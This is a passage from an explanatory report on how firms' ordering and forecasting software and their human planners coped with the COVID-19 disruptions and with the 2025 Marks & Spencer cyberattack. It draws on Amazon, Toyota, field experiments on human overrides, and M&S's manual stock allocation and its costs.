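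These corrections went on for months. Marketplace (2020) reported in September that grocers' ordering models were still predicting poorly, half a year after the first rush. None of these accounts records how many recommendations employees changed or whether the changes improved the orders, which only field studies of overrides can measure.

### Amazon closes its warehouses to most goods

Amazon's managers still intervened during the disruptions, even though the company had moved many of its buyers to other work by 2020 and so seemed likely to be unable to. They imposed a rule so broad that they hardly needed buyers to apply it.

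On 17 March Amazon told sellers in *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020) that household staples and medical supplies were running out. It said it would give these and other high-demand goods priority at its warehouses, and that sellers could not create new shipments of anything else until 5 April. Suppliers to Amazon's own retail business faced similar limits. The World Economic Forum's *Amazon warehouses will receive only vital supplies in the U.S. and Europe* (2020) lists the permitted categories: baby products, health and household items, beauty and personal care, groceries, industrial and scientific supplies, pet supplies, and books.

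Seven categories determined what could enter a network that stocked hundreds of millions of products. A manager could write such a rule in an afternoon, and Amazon's computers could enforce it by disabling a form. But the rule was crude, because it treated shampoo as essential and a camera as inessential regardless of what the customer needed. It also did not remove stock already in the warehouses. On 6 April The Markup (2020) found a prom dress for sale with delivery in about five days.

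Amazon also tried to sell less. It removed features that nudge customers to buy more, cancelled its Mother's Day and Father's Day discounts, and cut its advertising on Google, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon Removed Purchase Nudges to Mitigate COVID-19 Demand, WSJ Reports* (2020). A retailer whose forecast is too low normally has to find more goods, but Amazon could bring demand closer to what its warehouses could handle.

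Amazon's own explanation of the shortages concerns its warehouses more than its forecasts. On a call with investors, transcribed in Rev's *Amazon (AMZN) Q1 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2020), chief financial officer Brian Olsavsky said that Amazon usually spends months preparing for a busy season, but this time had no chance to. Delivery was still fast, but moving goods into and out of the warehouses took longer while employees kept six feet apart and new recruits learned the job. Amazon hired 175,000 people, and Olsavsky expected costs related to COVID-19 to rise from over $600 million in the first quarter to $4 billion or more in the second, most of it for labour. He had an interest in blaming the pandemic instead of his company's forecasts, but the spending supports his account, since Amazon could have spent far less if the main problem had been bad orders.

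Olsavsky could not say when delivery times would return to normal. Amazon had already begun to relax its limits on other goods by the end of April, but it moved Prime Day, its annual summer sale, to 13 and 14 October, as GeekWire reported. Keith Zackrone, who directed software development for inventory planning, later called the pandemic "a peak that lasted two years".

During those two years the software took over more of the emergency work. Before the pandemic, Amazon's scientists ran a program for rationing warehouse space in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year. Amazon says they were soon running it all year in perhaps a dozen. They also changed the inventory software so that it could prioritize urgent goods such as baby food over items like camera lenses. The managers' rule of March had made a similar distinction by category, but the software could make finer ones. Amazon also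 credits its forecasting models with raising the availability of goods at Amazon Fresh, its grocery service, by 15% after the outbreak. Although Amazon is reporting on its own product, the figure suggests that some forecasting systems remained useful throughout.

### A food maker goes back to spreadsheets

One manufacturer of canned foods did put its planning systems aside. It was already working with researchers when the pandemic began, and they later recreated its experience in a computer simulation. Jason Merrick of Virginia Commonwealth University describes the work in VCU News' *Short-term, agile planning proved to be best approach during pandemic*.

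The firm's restaurant sales vanished in March 2020, while demand for its ordinary products rose by almost a third in a couple of weeks, growth it would normally expect to take several years. It could not build new production lines in time, so it tried four other measures at once. It forecast one week ahead, instead of one month ahead for finished goods and four months ahead for buying ingredients. It planned production by the week instead of by the month. It ran its factories six days a week instead of five, and it cut its range from 158 products to 15.

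Because the firm took all these measures at once, no one could tell from its sales figures alone which had worked. Dohmen, Merrick and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated the supply chain in *When preemptive risk mitigation is insufficient*, covering the year before the outbreak and the three months from March to May. After checking that the simulation reproduced the firm's actual stock and service, they tested the measures in different combinations. Shorter forecasts and weekly plans together helped most. The extra shift mattered less. According to the simulation, the firm could also have kept making all 158 products.

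The managers doubted that last result because their planners were already working long hours and might have made mistakes or burned out. The arithmetic supports them. Planning 158 products once a month takes 158 product plans, while planning them weekly takes about 685 a month. With only 15 products, weekly planning takes about 65 a month, fewer than before the crisis. So even if the factories didn't need a smaller range, cutting it may have made weekly planning possible.

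To plan this way, the firm set aside its existing processes and used spreadsheets instead of its planning systems, which had been built for long-range efficiency. This is the closest case in the pandemic to a sustained manual fallback. The fallback lasted at least as long as the weekly planning that the researchers simulated, and it worked well enough to keep the business supplied. The simulation compared long and short planning periods, so it does not show that spreadsheets are better than planning software. Software designed to plan one week ahead might have done as well with less overtime. The firm also had unusually few products to plan, even before it reduced the number.

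### Full order books, closed factories and thin stocks

Some shortages would have happened even with perfect forecasts. INFORMS's *Has COVID-19 ‘broken’ our food supply chain?* (2020) explains that the American food system has two roughly equal parts, one supplying shops and the other restaurants, schools and canteens. They use different packaging, sizes and sometimes crops. Potatoes grown for frozen chips, for example, don't suit the fresh market well. When restaurants closed, farmers dumped milk while shoppers found gaps on the shelves, and no ordering program could have turned one supply into the other overnight. Almost 60% of American pork processing capacity was in 15 plants, so a COVID-19 outbreak at one of them affected the whole country.

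Buyers who placed sensible orders also ran into these limits. In RetailWire's *Will old-time retailing skills fix the supply chain mess created by COVID-19?*, retail practitioner Richard Hernandez described adjusting an old warehouse system to keep orders moving while taking daily calls about orders that arrived half full or not at all. Digital Commerce 360 (2020) reports that the toy company Exploding Kittens faced factory closures in China and had no stock left at Amazon while its sales rose by 100% to 300%. When all three happen at once, it is hard to judge a forecast from an empty shelf.

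People also made mistakes. A consultant writing for the World Economic Forum (2020) had heard from manufacturers who couldn't tell whether a hospital or grocery chain had placed one order or ordered the same thing three times. Anxious buyers have good reason to order from several suppliers and cancel later, but the suppliers then see demand that doesn't exist. The consultant also complained that many companies made little use of data analysis in their supply chains. Those companies suffered in 2020 too, although they had few algorithms to depend on.

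The car industry is a better test, because competing firms faced the same shortage with different preparations. In the usual account, many car makers cancelled orders for computer chips when sales collapsed in the spring of 2020. Chip makers then sold the capacity to electronics companies, and the car makers had to wait when car sales recovered. A program extrapolating from that spring's sales would have cut the orders, but so would a manager who expected a long recession. The cancellations alone don't show which was responsible, but human misjudgement is more likely, because executives usually make the decision to cancel a large supply contract. Lockdowns also increased demand for electrical goods, so car makers would probably have faced a chip shortage even if none had cancelled.

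The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage cost the auto industry $210 billion in lost sales in 2021, according to Fortune (2022). General Motors had cut production by 278,000 vehicles by May, while Toyota kept its American production lines at close to 90% of capacity through June.

Toyota's advantage came largely from a decision its managers made after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which disrupted its suppliers so badly that production outside Japan took six months to recover. Toyota drew up a list of 500 parts that needed a secure supply and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long a new order took to arrive. Shirouzu's *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* attributes these figures to people at Toyota and in the chip business. Toyota's finance chief gave a range of one to four months for various components, according to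 Asharq Al-Awsat. Toyota paid for the stock by giving suppliers back part of the price cuts it demanded from them each year.

This is safety stock on a large scale, with the amount tied to the lead time. If the bean warehouse had started the first morning with about 3,000 more cases as safety stock, equal to 30 days of normal sales, it would have kept its customers supplied until the delivery came, even with the same bad forecast. Its managers could have chosen to hold that much, but it would have cost money every year and looked like waste in most years.

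After 2011, Toyota built a database called Rescue that maps its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that the database cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota also had engineers who understood how chips were made, because it had designed and manufactured some of its own for three decades. It transferred its chip plant to its supplier Denso in 2019, and one of Shirouzu's sources worried, "We may be losing our grip on technology."

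The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the stockpile, because Toyota also differed from its rivals in its knowledge and its relations with suppliers. Fortune credits the company with delaying the effects of the shortage, not with escaping them. Still, dependence on algorithms does not easily explain the difference between Toyota and General Motors, and neither company's factories stood idle because staff had forgotten how to order chips.

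### More planners, more stock or more automation

There is little evidence that firms hired more people to plan, as they might have if they had concluded that they relied too heavily on software. Beal advised companies to depend more on good demand planners, and Bain recommended adding expert judgement to forecasts, but this advice from consultants doesn't show that companies hired more planners. Amazon's 175,000 recruits went into warehouses and delivery, and the canned food manufacturer got its extra planning from longer hours.

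The evidence for more stock is better, especially in the car industry. Fortune reports that many manufacturers, including General Motors, began to copy Toyota's supply chain practices. General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, said in September 2021 that the company would deal directly with chip makers and might set up joint ventures with them. *The organizational side of a disruption mitigation process* also lists extra inventory among the common responses to the pandemic in the research it reviews, but does not count how many firms chose it.

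Banker recounts in *Walmart’s Earnings Call Is A Delight For Supply Chain Professionals* that mismatches between supply and demand left Walmart with too much inventory for several quarters. The retailer later reduced inventory by 4.5% in its American stores and by more than 8% at Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, while keeping more products available. It partly credited AI and was investing in further automation. A retailer that cuts stock because its forecasts have improved has less to fall back on if the forecasts fail again.

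Automation is the best-documented response to the disruptions, although the pandemic did not cause all of it. Amazon switched on its multi-echelon system in 2020 but had begun designing it in 2016. Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon’s inventory planning system* describes three live trials from 2018 onwards, the second of which went badly. The pandemic may have made such a system more valuable, and Amazon did not abandon it.

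Kahn also reported a proposal to keep a second kind of forecasting model for emergencies. It would be less efficient in normal times but less likely to fail when the data become unusual. Keeping it would cost much less than keeping a reserve of planners, and it would help when the main forecast is wrong, but not if the computers running both models went down.

That difference limits what we can learn from 2020 and 2021 about whether firms can take decisions back from algorithms. The software was often wrong, but it still counted stock, sent orders to suppliers and handled the many products whose sales had barely changed, so employees could spend their time on toilet paper and flour. Suppose a grocer has 26,000 products, the size of Morrisons' range, and each forecast takes a planner five minutes a week. Correcting the worst 5% takes about 108 hours a week, or three planners. Forecasting the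 whole range takes 54 planners, not counting the work of dividing stock among the stores. The pandemic showed that many firms could do the smaller job, but apart from the canned food manufacturer, few had to attempt anything like the larger one.

A much thinner account describes a firm that took back all its buying. In Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *When Supply Chain Planning Gets Freaky, You Need Machines and People*, an employee of the planning software company ToolsGroup recalls a business that replaced all its buyers with an IBM program called Inven. The program could not handle unusual demand, and the business brought the buyers back in less than a year. The account comes from a software vendor and gives neither the business's name nor the date. If the account is accurate, the business could probably bring its buyers back so quickly in large part because they had left only recently.

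## What human overrides are worth: the field studies

A firm that delegates its buying may eventually lose its buyers' skill, which would make the decision harder to reverse. How much the firm loses depends on whether overrides like those of 2020 usually improve its orders. If its buyers' overrides usually lost money, the firm has given up little in ordinary times, but if they made money, delegation has a cost that doesn't appear in the accounts.

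An override is hard to value because, as in Amazon's warehouses, nobody sees how the software's own choice would have turned out. Some researchers get around this by randomly assigning stores to use either the buyer's decision or the software's. Others compare the software's forecast and the employee's revision of it with what customers bought. This second method is easier to apply to tens of thousands of decisions, but a more accurate forecast is not always more profitable.

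### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software used product histories, local car registrations and the weather to recommend which underperforming parts to remove from stores. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in most stores and the software's recommendations in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

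Following the merchants' vetoes lowered profitability by 5.77% overall. The vetoes raised it by more than 23% on products new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers think the merchants did well on new parts because they could ask the suppliers about them. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers had these conversations all the time. While a car is under warranty, its dealer handles the repairs and buys parts directly from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer learns which ones fail long before an independent retailer has sold many. The software had neither this information nor any sales history for the new parts.

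The average effect therefore depends on how much of a firm's profit comes from new products. Suppose, for illustration, that merchants' vetoes lower profit by 7% on older products and raise it by 23% on new ones. Vetoes would then lower total profit by about 5.8% at a firm where new products bring in 4% of profit, but raise it by 2% at a firm where they bring in 30%. A toy company or a fashion chain may be closer to the second case than a car-parts retailer is.

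The average loss is also less certain than the gain on new products. When the researchers reran the analysis with other assumptions, the loss often passed only a lenient statistical test, which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten. The gain passed a much stricter test each time.

A newer experiment found the opposite effect on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain whose merchants could change a forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. The merchants' changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

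New products can't easily account for this gain. Only 521 of the 17,476 products that Kesavan and colleagues studied, or 3%, were in their growth stage. If those products also brought in 3% of the profit, they would have had to become about 165% more profitable to produce the whole gain. The 24 merchants probably improved the results for established parts too, although Kesavan and Kushwaha had found that merchants lost money on those.

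One possible reason is that the merchants intervened at a different point. A veto over removal is all or nothing and replaces the software's decision, whereas a merchant who changes a forecast gives the algorithm information that it then uses to work out how much stock is justified. Amazon's staff similarly improved its forecasts for white socks by correcting the data. The decisions also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it does make the 5.77% loss a poor guide to the effect of human involvement in general.

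### Planners cut forecasts better than they raise them

Long before these experiments, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) drew on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and the sales that followed. The companies were a retailer and three manufacturers, one each of medicines, food and household products. At each company, software produced a forecast, and forecasting, sales, marketing and production staff met to decide whether to change it. At three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it.

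The direction of the planners' changes also mattered. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, gives the median error before and after those changes, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Software's error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% |
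| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% |

A few huge mistakes barely change a median, but they can raise an average considerably. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the average error grew from 29.1% to 39.6%, even after the researchers had removed the most extreme cases. When the retailer's planners made a small increase, sales exceeded the software's forecast only 36% of the time, so the planners got the direction right less often than chance. When they made a large cut, they got the direction right 82% of the time.

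Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism, but the retailer's result arose because its staff often confused the forecast with a decision about how much to stock. A planner who expects to sell 100 units but enters 140 to avoid running out has made a 40% forecasting error, though 140 may be a sensible amount to order. Amazon deliberately built the same kind of caution into its forecasting software. The 43.2% in the table therefore overstates how badly the retailer's planners misjudged demand.

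The planners' changes also contained information that the planners had used badly. The researchers estimated how much weight each company's changes deserved, then applied those weights to later forecasts. For forecasts that the retailer's staff had raised, this reduced the average error from 47.7% to 27.4%, slightly below the software's 30.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting the software's forecast at the same time, but the result still suggests that the planners often noticed something real and overestimated its effect.

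The planners had little chance to learn from past errors, which their screens didn't show clearly. When the researchers asked about old changes, the planners couldn't explain them from their own notes. None of them was an expert in the statistics of forecasting. The study therefore measures how well people do with almost no feedback, and they may do much better with it.

In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones did best. This is a small gain for many hours of meetings, but a firm could keep most of the benefit by asking its planners to concentrate on forecasts that look much too high.

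Staff can override the order itself as well as the forecast behind it. In the field experiment behind *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders when the software recommended ordering, and rushed to order when it didn't. The researchers attribute this to behavioural biases. A full back room might justify waiting, but it is harder to think of a good reason for going against the advice in both situations.

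### Safety stock at an online grocer in 2020

The usual defence of human judgement is that it helps when conditions change suddenly. *Algorithm aversion during disruptions* (Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) tested this with records from 2020. Algorithm aversion means following one's own judgement over an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm would do better.

The researchers ran no experiment, but studied daily records of routine orders placed by purchasing managers at one distribution centre of a European online grocer. The records covered 17 kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables in the year to September 2019, and 28 products in 2020, including meat, drinks and toiletries. The grocer's software recommended enough stock to cover forecast demand until the next delivery, plus safety stock. Managers found the forecast hard to change, so they overrode the software by adjusting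 the safety stock, which was easy to change.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the managers had left the safety stock alone. They varied only the method for estimating how wrong the next forecast might be, since larger likely errors call for more safety stock. One method used the forecast errors of the past 30 days, which the researchers believe was the grocer's own. Another was exponential smoothing, which gives recent errors more weight:

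new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × (latest error)²

The variance is the square of the typical error, and β lies between 0 and 1. If forecasts for the bean warehouse usually miss by 20 cases and then miss by 100 on one day, the 30-day method raises the typical error from 20 to about 27 and keeps it there for a month. Smoothing with a β of 0.5, which also worked well in the simulation, raises it to about 72, but it falls to about 23 after five ordinary days. A third method, a more elaborate statistical model called GARCH, also follows changes in volatility.

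The researchers found no significant overall difference in availability (the share of days that ended with stock left) for 2019, but a large one for 2020. In 2020, using the grocer's own method without overrides would have raised availability by 8.9 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 84% to 93%. Adapting the method with either exponential smoothing or GARCH would have raised it by 13.6 points over the managers' orders. The managers had reacted to the disruption by adding too much safety stock, yet they still ran out more often. The simulated orders also needed no more stock on average, although the differences in stock and waste were less certain.

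The simulation probably overstates how well the software performed, because it treats recorded sales as demand. If the grocer sold out of apples by noon, its records leave out the apples customers would have bought that afternoon. The simulated software had to supply only the number sold, so its task was easier on the days when the managers had ordered too little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but could not correct for it. The study also covered only 28 products from a single distribution centre. Its result is a reason not to assume that people do better than software in a crisis, but it is too narrow to show that they generally do worse.

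*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which used data from a large retailer, found instead that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the models when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Their overrides did harm when they were responding to pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

Both findings could be right, because the two tasks call for different abilities. A planner may know that schools will close on Monday, which the software can't learn from last month's sales. Estimating how much the range of likely forecast errors has widened is a statistical problem, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people find it difficult. In a disruption, a firm may do best if its planners tell the software what has happened and leave the size of the safety stock to a method that adapts quickly.

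Calling the software AI may make that restraint harder. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one, and ran two laboratory experiments. After poor forecasts, planners made larger changes if the forecasts came from an AI system. They made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, so their trust did follow performance. The risk of overcorrection is greatest just after a shock, when the forecasts are at their worst.

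### When disagreeing costs the employee

These studies count the overrides employees chose to make, and employees have more to consider than whether the software is wrong. In their joint statement on AI in supply chains, Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which managers were more likely to blame staff for rejecting AI advice, even when the staff were right.

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran these experiments in a laboratory. Participants received an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgement, then other participants, acting as managers, decided their bonuses (ResponseSource, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*). Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that the managers paid less to people who departed from the advice, including those who got better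 results by doing so.

Suppose a buyer is 90% sure that the software has ordered too little. The firm would benefit from her overriding it. But if her manager pays a lower bonus for a successful override than for following the software, she loses money by overriding it, however sure she is. Amazon's buyers had a similar reason not to override the software, because they had to justify their changes.

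Hosseini Dolatabad, summarising Cohen and colleagues, concludes that when disagreeing feels risky, authority can gradually pass to the software without anyone deciding that it should. People then scrutinise questionable decisions less. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person who always agrees with the software adds nothing, which undermines the purpose of combining the two.

People may defer to algorithms even without a boss to blame them. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson ran four studies with 1,445 online workers and found that many followed wrong AI recommendations on simple image-classification tasks. They attribute this partly to the legitimacy people grant algorithms at work. These workers had much less at stake than a buyer who knows her suppliers, so the share who defer in a purchasing department could be quite different.

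How easy or risky it is for employees to override the algorithm also affects what the field studies measure. When overriding is easy, employees act on weak hunches as well as good information, and the average override looks poor. When it is risky, they may make only the changes they are surest of. The average could then improve even as the firm loses many smaller but worthwhile corrections. But a low rate of overriding doesn't guarantee good overrides. The retailer in the study by Fildes and colleagues changed between 8% and 14% of its forecasts, far fewer than the manufacturers did, and got worse results when it raised forecasts.

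Firms can also make it easier for employees to contribute what they know. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a drinks vending-machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts. This resembles the arrangement at the spare-parts chain, where merchants raised profit by changing an input.

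### Which skills are worth keeping

A firm could try to block only the bad overrides. The online fashion retailer Zalando did this with prices, which its algorithms usually set but employees could change. In *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two experiments there, covering more than 700,000 products. When Zalando blocked the changes rated poor based on a forecast of profit margins, its profits rose significantly. When it blocked all changes, revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, so the employees' good changes had added about as much profit as their bad ones had lost.

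A firm that looked only at the second experiment might conclude that its staff added nothing and remove them. It would then lose their good decisions along with the bad, when it might have earned more by keeping only the good ones. Pricing is a different task from ordering, but the 5.77% average at the car-parts retailer also combines good and bad decisions.

Cohen and colleagues cite research on large retailers in which store managers frequently changed the staff schedules their software produced, and these changes were associated with higher labour productivity. Here too, the managers had information the software lacked, about local conditions and what individual employees, particularly new ones, could do. But better managers may have both changed more schedules and run more productive stores.

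Overrides therefore don't always lose money, and a firm may lose something valuable when the skill behind them fades. Vetoes on mature car parts and many upward changes to forecasts fit the pattern of loss, but the newer car-parts experiment and the large cuts that planners made do not. There is good evidence that human judgement helps with new products, but the evidence on disruptions conflicts. Much of the profit evidence comes from car parts, where products sell slowly and merchants have unusually good contacts.

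Neither view settles whether a firm could manage without its software, because in all these studies the software was running and employees were changing or rejecting its output. If the software stopped, a merchant whose vetoes had made its decisions 6% less profitable might still be very valuable, because the alternative would be to repeat last week's order. Another, who had added 5% by correcting forecasts, might be helpless after always relying on the algorithm to turn a forecast into stock for hundreds of stores.

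The most profitable way to divide the work between merchants and the algorithm may make an outage harder to handle. George Mason University suggests that the car-parts retailer might let merchants choose which products to carry and let the algorithm distribute them among the stores. That would use what the merchants learn from suppliers and give them more time to learn it. But the merchants would no longer practise deciding which store gets what, which they would have to do every day if the system went down.

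## Marks & Spencer, 2025: months of allocating food by hand

In April 2025, Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British retailer that sells own-brand food and clothing, lost the use of much of its planning software for months. Attackers got into its computers on 17 April by impersonating someone, partly through another company. M&S discovered them two days later and shut down many of its systems to keep them from going further.

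M&S was a much harder test of whether a firm can keep making these decisions by hand than the canned food manufacturer that went back to spreadsheets in 2020. The manufacturer had 158 products and chose when to switch. M&S had thousands of products, most of them fresh, and more than 1,000 shops, and it had no time to prepare.

### Sending food without knowing what the shops had

According to Marks & Spencer's *Interim Results for the 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), the company had to disconnect its warehouse management systems, which track goods in the depots and direct their movement. Without them it had to stop taking online orders, and employees did the forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. M&S also shut down some food systems as a precaution. FoodNavigator's *Major retailer hit by cyber attack* (2025) reported on 29 April that the company had confirmed "pockets of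 limited availability in some stores".

Victoria McKenzie-Gould, the company's corporate affairs director, told MPs in July that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The shops stayed open throughout, but staff had to deal with other failures besides deliveries. The Grocer reported that defrost alarms in the chiller cabinets had stopped working, so employees kept checking the temperatures themselves.

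The food business has 1,050 stores and 13 distribution centres, and more than 70% of its range is fresh and chilled goods, according to Retail Gazette's *M&S Food deploys RELEX tech to boost availability and cut waste* (2026). An industry veteran quoted in the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack* mentioned 7,000 products. Even if the average store sold only a quarter of them, and each decision took the ten seconds assumed earlier for Morrisons, making one decision a day for each product in each store would take more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

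M&S had to resort to allocating stock by hand. In a presentation transcribed in MarketBeat's *Marks and Spencer Group H1 25/26 Earnings Report* (2025), its chief executive, Stuart Machin, said that employees "manually pushed and allocated stock to our stores".

Ordinarily, an ordering program subtracts what a shop already has from what it should have. If a shop should open with 120 sandwiches and has 30 left that will keep for another day, the program sends 90. But with its systems off, M&S "didn't have a clear stock view", as Machin told analysts in Stock Alarm's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call*. An employee who doesn't know about the 30 sends 120, and the shop opens with 150. If customers buy 100 a day, 50 are left after the first day, and the surplus grows each day until the shop marks sandwiches down or throws them away. Shop staff could see the surplus, but to correct the next delivery,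 someone would have had to collect counts from a thousand shops every day.

Greencore, which makes sandwiches, rolls and wraps for M&S, went back to pen and paper for its orders. "You revert to how it was 25 years ago," its chief executive, Dalton Philips, told the BBC. Greencore no longer had its usual detailed forecasts, so it raised deliveries by a fifth before a bank holiday weekend and sent the shops more food than it had sent at Christmas. It added shifts at its Northampton factory, which is dedicated to M&S, put more lorries on the road and lent a few of its employees to important London stores.

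If a shop gets 120 sandwiches instead of 100 and its customers buy the usual 100, one sandwich in six goes unsold. Customers probably bought more than usual that weekend, so the real share was presumably lower. Philips, speaking as a supplier, said the manual system "works well", but the cost of the unsold food appeared in M&S's accounts.

M&S could send food to its shops almost at once, but took longer to do so well. Some shelves were empty in late April, and about a month later S&P Global (2025) still described availability as reduced but improving. Around the same time, Machin said stock was flowing well, according to Computer Weekly.

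People disagree about how much of this M&S had planned. An anonymous insider told Sky News that the company had no business continuity plan for such an attack and that staff were working things out as they went along. A spokesperson replied that M&S had robust plans and an experienced team, as Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Marks and Spencer lacked business continuity plan amid ongoing cyber attack chaos* reports. The chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the company had run cyberattack simulations the year before. But he also said that when systems fail "you improvise a way through", which suggests the simulations had not included detailed instructions for allocating food on paper.

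### What full shelves cost

In the half-year to 27 September 2025, Food sales rose 7.8% to £4,531.9 million. The timing of Easter helped, and so did higher prices, since the volume sold in Britain rose only 2.8%. Food's operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after running costs, fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. Marks & Spencer blamed the fall largely on waste and markdowns, the price cuts used to clear food before it expires, and said manual allocation had caused both.

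A rough estimate of the damage compares what Food earned with what it would have earned at the previous year's margin:

5.1% × £4,532 million = £231 million

£231 million − £89 million = £142 million

The £142 million probably overstates the cost of manual work, because Food's costs were rising anyway. Higher national insurance contributions (a payroll tax) and a new packaging levy cost the whole company more than £50 million in the half-year. Food's share of the levy was £24.5 million, according to Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). Subtracting that alone leaves about £117 million.

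But the gap also hides a saving. M&S breaks down the change in Food's margin by type of cost, and multiplying each part of that change by Food's sales gives a rough amount in pounds.

| Part of the business | Change in margin, in percentage points | Approximate effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin (sales minus the cost of goods, including waste) | −3.5 | −£159 million |
| Shop costs | −0.4 | −£18 million |
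| Logistics | −0.1 | −£5 million |
| Technology | +0.1 | +£5 million |
| Central costs | +0.8 | +£36 million |
| Total | −3.1 | −£141 million |

Central costs fell because M&S set aside less for bonuses. Without that saving, the gap would have been nearly £180 million, so £142 million is not a strict upper limit.

The gross margin is a better place to look for the waste. Subtracting the packaging levy from the £159 million leaves about £134 million. Part of this may be due to M&S cutting the prices of some basic foods, but it excludes overtime in the shops and the extra transport that manual work required.

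Alison Dolan, the finance chief, gave a similar figure of £127 million in the presentation that MarketBeat transcribed. That equals the fall in Food's profit from the year before, so it seems to be based on the assumption that Food would otherwise have earned the same profit again. She said the damage was about £30 million more than the company had expected because restoring the ordering systems took longer than planned.

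M&S shut its systems down about three weeks into the half-year, and waste was close to normal again in September. If the whole £134 million fell in the roughly 19 weeks between, manual allocation cost about £7 million a week. Food would have earned nearly £9 million a week at its old margin, so it probably stayed just above break-even while people were doing the allocation.

Food's later results support M&S's explanation that criminals caused its bad half-year, though the company had an obvious reason to blame them. Food's margin was 6.9% in the six months after the systems returned, up from about 5.6% in the same months a year earlier, which also included Christmas. For the full year, Food made £444.5 million, down from £491.8 million, and its margin fell from 5.4% to 4.6%. The £47 million fall understates the cost of the manual months because the full year also includes the unusually good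 months that followed.

Machin said filling the shelves was the right thing to do for customers. It kept them coming. Food sales grew 8.5% in the three months to September, faster than in either of the next two quarters, when the systems were working again.

Whether it was also cheaper depends on how many sales emptier shelves would have lost. Suppose M&S keeps 30p of each pound of food sales after paying for the goods. Sales would then have to fall by about £450 million, roughly 13% of what Food sold in those 19 weeks, to reduce profit by £134 million. Cautious deliveries might not have lost that much at first. But customers who find gaps week after week may start shopping elsewhere, and M&S was trying to persuade them to do their whole weekly shop in its stores. Some food would also have been wasted even with cautious deliveries, because employees still couldn't see which shops had too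 much.

### Why clothing took longer

The clothing business, which also sells homeware and beauty products, did much worse. Its sales fell 16.4% in the half-year, and its profit dropped from £243.4 million to £46.1 million.

Shop sales fell by only 3.4%, but online sales for the half-year fell by 42.9%. About a third of clothing and home sales are normally online, and M&S took no online orders from late April to early June. An employee can send a rack of shirts to a shop without knowing exactly what is on it, and customers will buy whatever fits them. An online order is for a particular shirt in a particular size, so filling it requires an accurate record of what is in the warehouse and a way to find it. M&S had disconnected the systems that provided both. Home delivery resumed in June, but customers could not collect online orders from shops until August.

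Norman told MPs that each week without online trading cost roughly £10 million in profit. The website took no orders for about six weeks, so the total was a little over £60 million, about a third of the fall in clothing profit. The rest came from the slow return of online sales, gaps on the shelves and the expense of managing stock, including a temporary manual warehouse.

Mistakes also lasted longer in clothing than in food, because an unsold sandwich becomes waste within days, while a summer dress can sit in a warehouse until the winter sale. In November 2025 the company had enough clothing for 13 weeks of sales, two weeks more than a year earlier. Its systems were back, but some of the goods were in the wrong place. The company bore most of the cost of clearing the surplus in the second half of the year, when clothing profit was still about 29% lower than a year before and food profit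 was 29% higher.

Dolan put the company-wide loss of trading profit in the first half at £324 million, or about £14 million a week counting from the shutdown. In May, Deutsche Bank analysts had estimated £15 million a week, according to the Irish Examiner's *Clothing shortages, food waste, and millions lost each day*. Insurers paid £100 million.

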